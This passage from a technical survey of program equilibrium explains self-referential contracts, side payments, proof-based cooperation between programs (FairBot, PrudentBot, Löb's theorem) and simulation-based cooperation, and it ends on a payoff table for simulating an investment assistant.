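A contract can refer to its own number without containing that number. The construction starts from a template with two blanks: "Cooperate if the other contract's number is the number of the text that results from taking text __ and writing __ in its blanks. Otherwise defect." The template is also a text, so it has a number, say 4021. Writing 4021 in both blanks gives a finished contract that cooperates only if the other contract has the number of the text that results from taking text 4021 and writing 4021 in its blanks.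 Text 4021 is the template, so the resulting text is the finished contract itself. The finished contract therefore cooperates only if the other contract has the same number as it does.

If both states adopt this contract, both cooperate. If only one adopts it, that state defects against the other. This is CliqueBot again, with the template serving the same purpose as the stored half of Howard's BASIC program. The method also lets two *different* contracts refer to each other, so the full and partial exemptions need no special terms.

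Peters and Szentes use it to prove a folk theorem for any number of players. In the version without randomisation, a combination of actions can be an equilibrium outcome exactly when every player gets at least the punishment level. As in Tennenholtz's proof, the others punish a player who submits the wrong text. No player can get less than the punishment level in equilibrium, because a player can always submit a contract that leaves all its actions open and then choose the best one.

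Their language can express contracts that no computer can run. This gives it an advantage over CliqueBot, because a contract can depend on what the other contract does rather than how it is worded. For example, it can cooperate with every contract that is logically equivalent to a given one, even if the wording differs by an extra space or a renamed variable. No program can do this in general, because no program can always decide whether two programs compute the same function.

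A clause about logical equivalence can make a contract robust to differences in wording, but the contract may then be impossible to enforce. Peters and Szentes want the parties to be able to work out their own obligations once they can see all the contracts, with a court to turn to if someone fails to perform. Whether the equivalence holds always has a correct answer, but a judge may have no method of finding it. The contracts in Peters and Szentes's own proof avoid this problem because they compare only numbers and a computer can run them, but they are as sensitive to wording as CliqueBot.

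Celik and Peters, in *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design*, note that most other work in this line, including that of Kalai and colleagues, avoids infinite regress by restricting which contracts the players may use. Forges (2013), in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment*, extended the folk theorem to players with private information.

### Promises to pay

People also bind themselves by promising money. Tennenholtz describes an outsider whose only power is that everyone believes its promises to pay. Two users must each choose between a fast machine, worth 6 to a user who has it alone, and a slow one worth 4. Sharing a machine halves its value to each user. The outsider wants them to choose different machines, so it promises to pay user 1 10 if both choose the fast machine, and user 2 10 if both choose the slow one. User 1 now does better with the fast machine and user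 2 with the slow one, whatever the other chooses, so they choose different machines and the outsider pays nothing.

An outsider can produce an outcome for free in this way exactly when the outcome is already a Nash equilibrium. Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is not one, so the outsider would have to pay each cooperator 1, or 2 in all, to remove the temptation to defect. The players would gain 4 between them, so it seems natural for them to put up the money themselves.

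Jackson and Wilkie (2005), in *Endogenous games and mechanisms*, studied games in which players make binding offers of payments that depend on the actions taken, and then play. They found that the outcome is not always efficient, even though players can pay each other for helpful actions, everyone knows all the payoffs, and making an offer costs nothing.

With the payoffs used here, the players can sustain cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma if each offers the other exactly 1 for cooperating. The offer covers the cost of cooperating, and if both cooperate, the payments cancel out and each player gets 2. Row can't do better by changing its offer. If Row cooperates, Column can secure 2 by defecting, which is the 3 it gains from Row's cooperation minus the 1 it promised. That leaves at most 2 for Row, since the game never yields more than 4 in total. If Row defects, the two get at most 2 between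 them and Column can secure 0, so Row again gets at most 2.

Side payments remove the mutual-defection equilibrium that survives with mediators and readable programs. Suppose both players expect defection and neither plans to offer a payment. Row can instead offer Column 1.1 to cooperate. Column then cooperates and ends with 0.1, while Row defects and ends with 1.9.

But offers can also do harm, as this last move shows. Row defects and offers Column a small payment to cooperate, so Column gets none of the gains that Row's own cooperation would bring. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, Row gets at most 2 this way, which is no more than it gets from mutual cooperation. If a lone defector got 4 instead of 3, Row would get almost 3. Both players could try this, and together they would need almost 6 to be satisfied, but the game yields at most 4 in total.

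This problem is severe in the fight-or-relinquish game. Suppose Row offers Column 4 to relinquish, which would leave Row with 6. Column can respond with its own offer to return any payment Row makes and to pay Row 2.5 if Row relinquishes while Column fights. Because Row's payment would be returned, Column does better by fighting, whatever Row does. Row then gets 2 by fighting and 2.5 by relinquishing, so it relinquishes, and Column gets 7.5 instead of 4.

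Either player can do this to any offer the other makes, and can get almost 8 by paying slightly more than 2. The game never yields more than 10 in total, so if neither player randomises its offer, at least one gets 5 or less and would gain by changing its offer. Each player wants to be the one who buys the other out, and each can cancel the other's payments by sending them back. The players can randomise over their offers, but then the offers they draw may be incompatible, and both may end up fighting.

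A bystander who takes no part in the game can fix this. Suppose Row promises to pay the bystander 100 if Row ever relinquishes. Column can no longer buy Row out for 2.5, because it would also have to cover the 100, and it can't return money that goes to someone else. Column may as well accept 2 from Row and relinquish, and Row keeps 8. This outcome is efficient but unequal, and a mirror-image equilibrium gives Column the 8. If both players made such promises at once, neither could afford to relinquish and both would fight. The promise doesn't work with only two players, because Row would owe the penalty to Column, and Column could promise to return it.

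*Alternate contracts for side payments* finds more of a certain type of efficiency when two players take turns making binding offers than when they make them simultaneously.

The players could also use the commitment devices of Kalai and colleagues, which let each player's commitment depend on the other's. Jackson and Wilkie's offers depend only on actions, so Row cannot withdraw its offer when Column promises to send the money back. With a commitment device, Row could commit to the coin-toss plan if Column submits the same plan, and to fighting if Column submits anything else. Column would then get 5 on average by agreeing and at most 2 by trying to be the buyer.

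## Cooperation by proof, 2013 to 2019

CliqueBot checks whether its opponent's source code matches its own, although its designer only cares about what the opponent will do. A program could instead read the opponent's code and try to prove that the opponent will cooperate. The main results on such programs came out of a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) workshop in Berkeley in April 2013. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano et al., 2014) gives the full theory, and *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein et al., 2014) gives a shorter version.

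### A program that searches for a proof

In a formal proof, every line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. A computer can check this, so it can also search for a proof by checking every possible text, shortest first. The programs in this section use Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. PA can express claims about programs because every program can be encoded as a number, called its Gödel number, and running it amounts to a calculation with numbers.

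FairBot cooperates exactly when such a search succeeds:

```
FairBot(opponent's code):
    if PA proves "the opponent cooperates with FairBot":  return C
    otherwise:                                            return D
```

FairBot can refer to itself by the same method as CliqueBot. It easily proves that CooperateBot cooperates, since CooperateBot's only instruction is to return C, so FairBot cooperates too. It finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates, so it defects. Because FairBot cooperates only after proving that its opponent does, it is unexploitable as long as PA is *sound*, meaning that everything PA proves is true.

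No computer can run FairBot as written, because its search for a proof has no length limit and never ends if no proof exists. LaVictoire and colleagues therefore let their programs consult an imaginary oracle that always gives the correct answer to whether PA proves a given sentence.

Vladimir Slepnev showed in an unpublished 2012 draft that two FairBots cooperate when they meet, using a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. The result is not obvious, because each FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other cooperates, which depends on what the other can prove about it, and so on. A proof that followed this chain step by step would never end, which might suggest that both searches fail and both programs defect. But mutual cooperation also seems consistent, because if there were a proof of it, both programs would find it and cooperate.

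### Löb's theorem

Let □P stand for the sentence "PA proves P", which PA can express because proofs have Gödel numbers too. Löb's theorem is that PA proves P whenever it proves □P → P ("if PA proves P, then P").

Since PA is sound, □P → P is true for every P, but Löb's theorem implies that PA can prove it only when PA can prove P itself. For example, if PA proved "if PA proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", it would also prove 0 = 1. That implication is equivalent to the claim that PA is consistent, so PA, if consistent, can't prove its own consistency. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which matters again for PrudentBot below.

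The proof of Löb's theorem uses three facts about provability:

- If PA proves A, then PA proves □A, because PA can reproduce the check of a given proof.
- PA proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B), because one can join a proof of A → B to a proof of A.
- PA proves □A → □□A, which is the first fact stated within PA.

It also uses a sentence Ψ that refers to itself: "If PA proves Ψ, then P." Peters and Szentes's template with two blanks shows how to construct such a sentence. Now suppose that PA proves □P → P. PA then proves each of these lines:

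| | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → P) | the construction of Ψ |
| 2 | □(Ψ → (□Ψ → P)) | line 1 and the first fact |
| 3 | □Ψ → □(□Ψ → P) | line 2 and the second fact |
| 4 | □Ψ → (□□Ψ → □P) | line 3 and the second fact again |
| 5 | □Ψ → □□Ψ | the third fact |
| 6 | □Ψ → □P | lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □P → P | the assumption |
| 8 | □Ψ → P | lines 6 and 7 |
| 9 | Ψ | lines 1 and 8 |
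| 10 | □Ψ | line 9 and the first fact |
| 11 | P | lines 8 and 10 |

The first six lines hold for any P and show that a proof of Ψ would yield a proof of P. With the assumption in line 7, PA can prove that if Ψ is provable, then P is true. This is what Ψ states, so PA has proved Ψ, and P follows.

The argument resembles Curry's paradox, in which the sentence "If this sentence is true, then P" seems to prove any P. Ψ refers to provability instead of truth, so the argument also needs line 7, which PA can prove only for some sentences.

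### Two FairBots

Suppose one designer writes FairBot in Python and another writes it in Java. Let A be the sentence "the Python program cooperates with the Java program", and B the sentence "the Java program cooperates with the Python program". PA can prove two implications from the code alone:

□A → B, because the Java program cooperates if PA proves that the Python program does.

□B → A, because the Python program cooperates if PA proves that the Java program does.

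A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of each half, so PA can also prove □(A and B) → (A and B). By Löb's theorem, PA then proves "A and B". Each program's search finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both return C. The proof does not require simulating one program's analysis of the other.

The same reasoning doesn't lead to mutual defection. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates and defects only if that search fails, so a proof of defection has no effect on it. The code therefore doesn't let PA prove "if PA proves that both defect, then both defect", although it does let PA prove the equivalent statement about cooperation.

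Two FairBots form a program equilibrium, since they cooperate with each other and neither is exploitable. Each designer gets a payoff of 2, the same as with two CliqueBots, but FairBots can cooperate even if their programs differ by a space or are written in different languages. LaVictoire and colleagues point out that Howard's and McAfee's CliqueBots would have defected against each other because they were written in different languages.

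The two FairBots don't need the same axioms, as long as their systems share enough to carry out the argument. Barasz and colleagues give the extreme example of one FairBot that assumes PA is consistent and another that assumes it is inconsistent, which still cooperate with each other. The false axiom would make the second FairBot do worse against some other opponents, though. An opponent that cooperates only if PA proves 0 = 1 will defect, but the second FairBot would prove that this opponent cooperates, so it would cooperate and get −1.

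Some pairs of programs can cooperate by proof without Löb's theorem. *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* describes a program that cooperates exactly when it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". If this program cooperates with FairBot, it has found such a proof. PA can verify that, so it can prove that the program cooperates. FairBot then finds that proof and cooperates too. This reasoning is itself a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates", so both programs cooperate. The argument requires that the program never cooperate for any other reason.

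### PrudentBot

FairBot gets 2 against CooperateBot, although it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this loss. Before it cooperates, PrudentBot also checks how its opponent would treat DefectBot:

```
PrudentBot(opponent's code):
    if PA proves "the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot"
    and PA+1 proves "the opponent defects against DefectBot":  return C
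    otherwise:                                                 return D
```

PA+1 consists of PA and one more axiom, that PA is consistent. CooperateBot fails the DefectBot check because it cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot and PrudentBot itself both pass. The payoffs are:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
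| **DefectBot** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **FairBot** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

Against these four opponents, PrudentBot never does worse than FairBot, and it gets 1 more against CooperateBot.

The DefectBot check needs the extra axiom in PA+1 because a program like FairBot defects only when its proof search fails. Proving that FairBot defects against DefectBot therefore requires proving that PA has no proof of the false sentence "DefectBot cooperates". An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so this requires assuming that PA is consistent. PA can't prove its own consistency, but PA+1 has it as an axiom. If PrudentBot used PA for both checks, FairBot and a copy of PrudentBot would both fail the DefectBot check, and PrudentBot would defect against them.

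With PA+1, both pass the DefectBot check, and PA can verify this. The only remaining question is whether the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot, and Löb's theorem settles it as it does for two FairBots. Barasz and colleagues note that using a still stronger system for the DefectBot check would let PrudentBot cooperate with more opponents without becoming exploitable.

*Comparing Payor & Löb* objects that cooperation shouldn't depend so heavily on details such as the choice of proof system. A reasoner who trusts two systems about equally would hardly expect the choice between them to decide whether two players cooperate.

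One could also object that FairBot's cooperation with CooperateBot is a virtue. Barasz and colleagues reply with an example that they admit is facetious. A person with a cold is deciding whether to go out and infect others. The virus could mutate and put the person in hospital, where it would have a small chance of causing a large outbreak, but it almost certainly won't mutate this way. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus plays CooperateBot, but nobody would feel obliged to infect friends in return. The example shows that cooperation doesn't always deserve a reward. The argument is less persuasive when CooperateBot represents a trusting person or institution, since most people would care about that player's loss.

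Critch and colleagues suggest a different reason to be interested in PrudentBot. In a population of programs, PrudentBots might drive out CooperateBots, which would make DefectBots less likely to survive because they would have no programs left to exploit.

### Settling a match without running it

FairBot and PrudentBot are both *modal agents*, which Barasz and colleagues named after modal logic, the branch of logic that studies operators such as □. A modal agent's action depends only on what is provable about how its opponent acts towards the agent itself and towards a fixed list of simpler modal agents. FairBot's list is empty, while PrudentBot's contains DefectBot. CliqueBot isn't a modal agent, because it can treat two opponents differently when their texts differ, even if they always act alike.

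Barasz and colleagues proved that when two modal agents play each other, their definitions always determine a single outcome. Promises to match the other player's action don't guarantee this, because they respond to the action itself, whereas a modal agent responds to what is provable about it.

A short calculation finds the outcome using Kripke semantics, which evaluates sentences at a series of levels. At level 0, every sentence of the form □P counts as true. At each higher level, □P counts as true if P was true at all lower levels. "PA+1 proves P" works in the same way, except that it ignores level 0. After finitely many levels, the agents' actions stop changing, and these are the actions they actually take.

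| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot against FairBot** | C | C | C | C |
| **FairBot against DefectBot** | C | D | D | D |
| **PrudentBot against DefectBot** | C | D | D | D |
| **PrudentBot against CooperateBot** | C | C | D | D |
| **PrudentBot against PrudentBot** | C | C | C | C |

FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at level 0 because "PA proves that DefectBot cooperates" counts as true there. At level 1, FairBot defects because DefectBot defected at level 0. Against its own copy, FairBot cooperates at every level because the copy never defects at a lower level.

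The last row also shows why PrudentBot needs PA+1. Its copy cooperates with DefectBot at level 0 and defects from level 1 on. The DefectBot check uses PA+1, which ignores level 0, so the copy passes at every level. If the check used PA, level 0 would count, the copy would fail from level 1 on, and the two would defect.

The researchers wrote a Haskell program that performs this calculation. Critch and colleagues describe it as efficient enough to run tournaments between dozens of modal agents, even though no computer could run the agents themselves.

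### No best agent

PrudentBot has to consult a third party, DefectBot, to tell FairBot from CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues proved that if a modal agent consults no third party, and PA can prove that it cooperates with FairBot, then it must also cooperate with CooperateBot. PA can also prove that FairBot finds this proof and cooperates in return, so FairBot's cooperation is as certain as CooperateBot's. The agent has no other information about its opponent, so it has to treat the two alike.

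PrudentBot does better than FairBot against CooperateBot because it checks how its opponent acts toward a third program, but no program is best against every opponent. For any program X, one can write an opponent that defects against X and cooperates with every other program. Against that opponent, X gets at most 0, while DefectBot gets 3.

Modal agents can't read an opponent's name or text, but they can still penalise it for its behaviour. For example, TrollBot cooperates only with programs that it can prove cooperate with DefectBot. CooperateBot gets 2 against TrollBot, while FairBot and PrudentBot get 0. In general, if two modal agents act differently towards at least one modal agent, there is a modal agent that cooperates with one of the two and defects against the other.

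Agents can be compared by whether anyone can exploit them, but the answer depends on which opponents are allowed. JustBot, for example, cooperates with any program that it can prove cooperates with FairBot. It acts exactly as FairBot does, so no modal agent can exploit it. But a program that compares texts could cooperate with FairBot's exact text and defect against all others, including JustBot. JustBot would cooperate with that program and get −1.

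Modal agents can also fail to cooperate with slow opponents. WaitFairBot defects up to some level K of the calculation and can cooperate only after that. Its defection at level 0 makes FairBot defect from level 1 on, so the two never cooperate. Barasz and colleagues state, without giving the full proof, that every modal agent that defects against DefectBot also fails to cooperate with WaitFairBot once K is large enough.

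"Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma" still calls PrudentBot "good enough" for the modal agents one might expect to meet, because a TrollBot or JustBot is unlikely to arise naturally. This judgement is informal, and the paper leaves open whether a useful definition of the best modal agent exists. It also doesn't claim that rational players will cooperate in practice. Its model assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of source code, and even programs with a limit on proof length might need impossibly long computations.

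### Proofs of limited length

MIRI reported that some readers objected to the use of oracles and doubted that all the results would hold for real computers. LaVictoire and colleagues had expected the results to hold, since logicians already knew versions of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. But Critch explains in *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4* that earlier work by the logician Pavel Pudlák didn't quite cover these agents, because their definitions often mention the length of the proofs about them. Critch published a version that covers them in *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (2019), after a 2016 preprint.

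FairBot now gets a proof budget *k*:

```
FairBot_k(opponent's code):
    check every text of at most k characters
    if one proves "the opponent cooperates with FairBot_k":  return C
    otherwise:                                               return D
```

This program always halts. Critch notes that FairBot_5 defects even against CooperateBot, because no proof fits into five characters. Critch and colleagues later called the same design DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof Of Cooperation".

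Critch's theorem concerns a proof system S and a statement p(*k*) about the number *k*, such as "FairBot_k cooperates with its own copy". In the simplified form that Critch and colleagues use, it reads:

*Suppose S proves that, for every k > k₁, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. Then there is a number k₂ such that S proves p(k) for every k > k₂.*

The function *f* sets the maximum length of the proofs that count. It must be computable and increasing, and must satisfy *f*(*k*) > *c* log *k* for some constant *c* > 0 and all sufficiently large *k*. The bound is logarithmic because a proof about FairBot_k has to mention *k*, and the number of digits in *k* grows like log *k* (a budget of a billion takes ten digits to write).

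For two copies of FairBot_k, *f*(*k*) = *k*. If S has a proof of at most *k* characters that FairBot_k cooperates with its copy, FairBot_k finds it and cooperates. The theorem's condition therefore holds, and S proves that the copies cooperate for every *k* greater than some *k*₂. Applying this single proof to a particular *k* adds only about log *k* characters, so for large *k* the resulting proof fits easily within the budget of *k* characters.

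The proof of the theorem follows the outline of Löb's but also tracks proof length. Löb's proof can go from a proof of A to a proof of □A regardless of how much longer the second proof is. With a budget, the extra length matters, so Critch and colleagues assume that the work of expanding and checking a proof grows only in proportion to its length. S must also be able to express numbers and computable functions, introduce abbreviations, and describe its own proofs and their lengths. For FairBot_k to be unexploitable, S must also be sound.

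The theorem doesn't show how large *k* must be. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) lists this as an open problem. The problem is to choose a specific proof system, show that it meets one of the technical conditions in Critch's theorem, and calculate a budget above which two copies cooperate. Levine would base the calculation on a "repaired cooperation argument", which suggests that some details of the original argument need correction. A more modest first step would be to run the search for two simple programs and record the smallest budget at which they cooperate.

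### Which programs cooperate

Critch also proved that two *G-fair* programs cooperate with each other once their proof budgets are large enough, even if the programs have different designs and their designers have never been in contact. Roughly, a program is G-fair if it cooperates with every opponent whose cooperation has a sufficiently short proof. The function G allows longer proofs for opponents with longer code.

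G-fairness requires a program to cooperate in certain cases but allows it to cooperate in others too. CooperateBot is therefore G-fair. So is a program that acts like FairBot_k but also cooperates with any opponent whose code contains the word "please", although anyone can exploit it by adding that word to DefectBot. A designer who wants a program that can't be exploited must check for that separately. FairBot_k is both G-fair and unexploitable.

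PrudentBot isn't G-fair, because it defects against CooperateBot, whose cooperation is very easy to verify. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether a version of PrudentBot with a proof budget would cooperate with a copy of itself.

The criterion rewards designers for writing code that others can analyse. If a program would cooperate but its code is too complicated for a short proof that it does, FairBot_k defects against it. The program then gets 0 if it is unexploitable and −1 if it cooperates anyway.

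### The cost of searching

FairBot_k could take far too long to run because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. With an alphabet of 50 characters, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ texts of 100 characters, and a useful proof may be much longer. Critch and colleagues acknowledge that the economist and computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld had raised this as a potentially prohibitive problem.

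They reply that Critch's theorem doesn't depend on the order in which a program checks possible proofs. If both programs first check the known proof that they cooperate, they finish in a fraction of a second. Checking a proof is much faster than searching for one, so a designer could publish a proof along with the program for others to try first.

This answers the objection for pairs of programs that someone has already analysed. A proof that works for one pair may need changes for another, and Critch and colleagues accept a trade-off between speed and how much the programs may differ. For unfamiliar opponents, they suggest using the heuristics that guide searches in existing proof software. In 2022, they conjectured that two copies of FairBot_k could run this way on an ordinary computer and cooperate.

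A better search order doesn't help when there is no proof to find. FairBot_k can stop early if it proves that its opponent defects, since a sound system can't also prove that the opponent cooperates. But if neither proof fits within the length limit *k*, FairBot_k has to check every text up to that limit before defecting. A smaller *k* shortens the search, but FairBot_k will then miss longer proofs and defect against some opponents that would have cooperated.

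## Cooperation by simulation, 2019 to 2025

A program can also find out what its opponent will do by running it. The simplest design copies the result:

```
CopyBot(opponent's code):
    run the opponent against CopyBot
    return the action it returns
```

CopyBot cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot without needing a matching text or a proof. But two CopyBots never act, because the first runs the second, which runs the first again, and so on. The same happens with two equally fast copies of Howard's TAT-FOR-TAT. Löb's theorem lets two FairBots avoid this recursion, and Duclaux and colleagues give this as their reason for focusing on proof-based programs.

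### Stopping at random

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, breaks the chain with one extra line:

```
GroundedFairBot(opponent's code):
    with probability ε:  return C
    otherwise:           run the opponent against GroundedFairBot
                         return the action it returns
```

Here ε is a small positive number, such as 0.01. When two copies meet, every program in the chain has probability ε of cooperating at once, which ends the chain. The probability that the chain reaches at least *n* simulations is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero, so the programs halt with probability 1. Counting the program that starts it, the average chain contains

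1 + (1 − ε) + (1 − ε)² + ... = 1/ε

programs, or 100 when ε is 0.01. The last program in the chain returns C, and every program above it copies that C. Two GroundedFairBots therefore always cooperate, however long the chain turns out to be.

To see whether a designer could do better, suppose designer 2 submits GroundedFairBot and designer 1 submits a program that defects against it with probability *q*. The simulated copy of designer 1's program receives the same input as the real one, so it also defects with probability *q*. GroundedFairBot runs this simulation with probability 1 − ε, so it defects with probability (1 − ε)*q*. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, designer 1 gains 1 by defecting and loses 3 when the other side defects. Designer 1's average payoff is therefore

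2 + *q* − 3(1 − ε)*q* = 2 − (2 − 3ε)*q*.

If ε is at most 2/3, this is never more than 2, so two GroundedFairBots are a program equilibrium. Within that limit, a designer who chooses a smaller ε deters defection more strongly but makes the programs take longer to run. With ε = 0.5, DefectBot gets 1.5 against GroundedFairBot, and the average chain contains two programs. With ε = 0.01, DefectBot gets only 0.03, but the average chain contains 100 programs.

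GroundedFairBot isn't quite unexploitable. It cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, so its designer gets −ε on average where FairBot's designer would get 0.

Oesterheld compares GroundedFairBot to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The program that ends the chain corresponds to the first round, and each program above it corresponds to a later one. Oesterheld converts other strategies for repeated two-player games into programs in the same way, and proves that the programs inherit properties of the strategies.

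Like tit for tat, GroundedFairBot responds in proportion. If a fault makes a program defect 5% of the time, CliqueBot always defects against it, but GroundedFairBot with ε = 0.01 defects slightly less than 5% of the time, and both designers still get about 1.9. Oesterheld told Filan (2026), in episode 49 of the podcast AXRP, that a harmless deviation clearly shouldn't ruin cooperation, but that game theory doesn't settle how much to punish a player for defecting slightly more often.

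### Three or more players

With three players, a program might want to simulate both of the others. Cooper and colleagues show that this brings back the problem of programs that never halt. Each program now starts two simulations with probability 1 − ε, each of those may start two more, and the number can grow faster than random stopping reduces it. Let *h* be the probability that a program halts. It halts if it acts at once, or if it starts two simulations and both of them halt:

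*h* = ε + (1 − ε)*h*²

For ε below 1/2, the program halts with probability *h* = ε/(1 − ε), which is 1/9 when ε = 0.1.

Each program could instead pick one of the others at random and copy it. This works in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which each cooperator gives everyone 1, including itself, and each defector keeps 2. A defector gains 1 but loses 1 for each of the other two players who defects in response. Cooper and colleagues calculate that cooperation is an equilibrium if ε is at most 1/3. The programs don't need to find out who defected first, because defecting punishes everyone.

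Other games require punishing one specific player. In an example from the same paper, players 2 and 3 can each give everyone 3 or keep 8 for themselves. Player 1 can take 3 from either of them and give it to the other. If everyone cooperates, each gets 6. Suppose player 1's program simulates player 2, and player 2 defects in the simulation. Player 2 may have defected first, or may have been punishing player 3 for an earlier defection. Player 1 can't tell from one simulation which of them to punish, and no choice of probabilities for simulating player 2 or player 3 solves the problem.

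Cooper and colleagues keep the simulations from running forever by having each program set their depth before it starts any. Suppose all the programs receive the same list of random numbers, beginning 0.62, 0.35, 0.04, and ε is 0.1. The first number below ε is the third, so the programs are in round 3 of an imaginary repeated game. Each program simulates all the programs on the list that starts at 0.04, which puts them in round 1, and then on the list that starts at 0.35, which puts them in round 2. It then chooses its own action based on what happened in both rounds. Every simulation belongs to an earlier round than the program that started it, so the process must end. The simulated programs can't detect that a later round exists.

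This method repeats many identical simulations. If at least two of the programs have ε below 1/2, the expected running time is infinite, even though the programs halt with probability 1. But each round contains only one distinct simulation per player, so a program can store each result and reuse it. The expected running time is then finite and grows no faster than some power of 1/ε, provided each program can choose its action quickly once it has the history.

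With a shared list, these programs achieve nearly a full folk theorem. They can sustain in equilibrium any payoffs that the players could reach by coordinating their actions, as long as each player gets strictly more than the punishment level. This includes payoffs that Tennenholtz's programs could not sustain. A player could still try to hide defections behind private random numbers, so the programs treat any action that depends on them as hidden and can punish players for hiding.

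### When the programs share no random numbers

If each program has its own list, the programs may be in different rounds, and one may notice a defection that another misses. When each player's action adds a fixed amount to everyone's payoff, whatever the others do, the programs can still reach any payoffs that don't require coordinated randomising and that give everyone more than the punishment level. The Prisoner's Dilemma used here has this property, as does the game in which player 1 must find the culprit. In the latter, full cooperation is stable if ε is below 1/6.

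Other games need more than one simulation of the same opponent. Suppose player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2, in which case it doubles to $6. Player 2 then either keeps all $6 (greedy) or returns $4 (fair). If player 1 simulates player 2 once and sends the money only if the simulated action is fair, player 2 can gain by being greedy a quarter of the time. Player 1 then sends the money with probability 3/4, and player 2 gets an average of $3 when it is sent, or $2.25 overall, compared with $2 from always being fair. If player 1 runs two independent simulations and requires both to be fair, the same strategy earns player 2 only about $1.69 on average. Player 2 then does best to submit a program that is always fair, and both simulations of it halt because it doesn't simulate anyone.

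Cooper and colleagues describe a three-pirate game in which no amount of simulation is enough to sustain full cooperation without a shared list. The pirates have 30 gold pieces and get 10 each if they all cooperate. If any pirate defects, up to two defectors get 14 each, with priority to the lowest-numbered, and the others get nothing. But if at least two pirates hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9, whatever the third pirate does. Two pirates can therefore limit the third to 9, and programs with a shared list can sustain the cooperative payoff of 10 each.

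Without the shared list, the two punishers may not act together. Suppose pirate 1 defects with probability 3/4, using a random number that stays the same throughout each simulation. Each of the other pirates then sees pirate 1 either defect in every round or cooperate in every round, and notices the plan with probability at most 3/4. Both hire lawyers at the same time with probability 9/16, which leaves pirate 1 with 9. The rest of the time pirate 1 averages 0.75 × 14 + 0.25 × 10 = 13. The overall average is

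(9/16 × 9) + (7/16 × 13) = 10.75,

which is more than 10. The others could punish by defecting instead, but pirate 1 would still average about 10.66.

Cooper and colleagues extend this to every program that learns about the others only by running them, provided no program punishes others by never halting. Without shared randomness, none of these programs can make full cooperation among the pirates an equilibrium. A pirate can cooperate in early rounds and defect in late ones, and another pirate can detect this only from an even later round. To deter pirate 1, pirate 2 must be in such a later round with probability at least 3/4. But pirate 2 could defect in only those rounds, so pirate 1 must be in an even later round with probability at least 3/4, and so on without end, which is impossible for programs that halt. Tennenholtz's programs avoid the problem by comparing texts.

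### One simulation for everyone

The players could instead share a device that simulates all of them together. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies such a device, which shows the players' agents a simulation of their game before they act.

A single simulation doesn't help in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Agents that have watched one know they are in the real game, where nobody will respond to their actions, so they defect. A fixed number of nested simulations fails too, because the agents can count them. Kovarik and colleagues therefore let the device run simulations within simulations, with a small chance (say 1%) each time that it won't run another. No agent, simulated or real, can then rule out being in a simulation that others are watching.

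Suppose the agents cooperate unless they have seen a defection in one of the simulations. An agent about to act is in the real game with probability 0.01, where defecting would raise its payoff by 1. With probability 0.99 it is in a simulation, where its defection would lead both real agents to defect, which would lower its payoff by 2. Cooperation is stable if the chance of refusal is at most 2/3, which is also the limit on ε for GroundedFairBot.

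Kovarik and colleagues prove that this arrangement is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated game in which players discount later rounds. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round and the real game to the last. The folk theorem for repeated games therefore applies, for any number of players, and it allows bad equilibria as well as good ones. For example, one player could demand that the other accept exploitation whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten. Kovarik and colleagues expect the arrangement to improve outcomes in practice, because each player must agree to use it and has no reason to agree if they would do worse than without it. This guards against equilibria worse than mutual defection, but a player might still accept a poor share of the gains.

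The agents must also be unable to tell a simulation from the real game. Kovarik and colleagues describe a case where this condition is easy to meet. Alice and Bob each authorise a third person to donate up to $100,000 for them, and each submits a program that takes a list of simulated donations and returns an amount. The program has no other input with which to identify the real run. If the agents instead had to send the money from their owners' online bank accounts, the third person would need to build a convincing copy of the bank's systems to simulate them.

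### When only one player can simulate

Often only one side can inspect the other, and inspection costs money. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, give the example of Alice, who has $100,000 and could let an AI assistant from a company called Bobble invest it. If the assistant cooperates, it makes a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split. If it defects, Bobble takes all $150,000. Alice can also pay a programmer $7,000 to simulate the assistant, and then trust Bobble only if the assistant would cooperate. The payoffs in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first, are:

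| | Bobble cooperates | Bobble defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Alice simulates** | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

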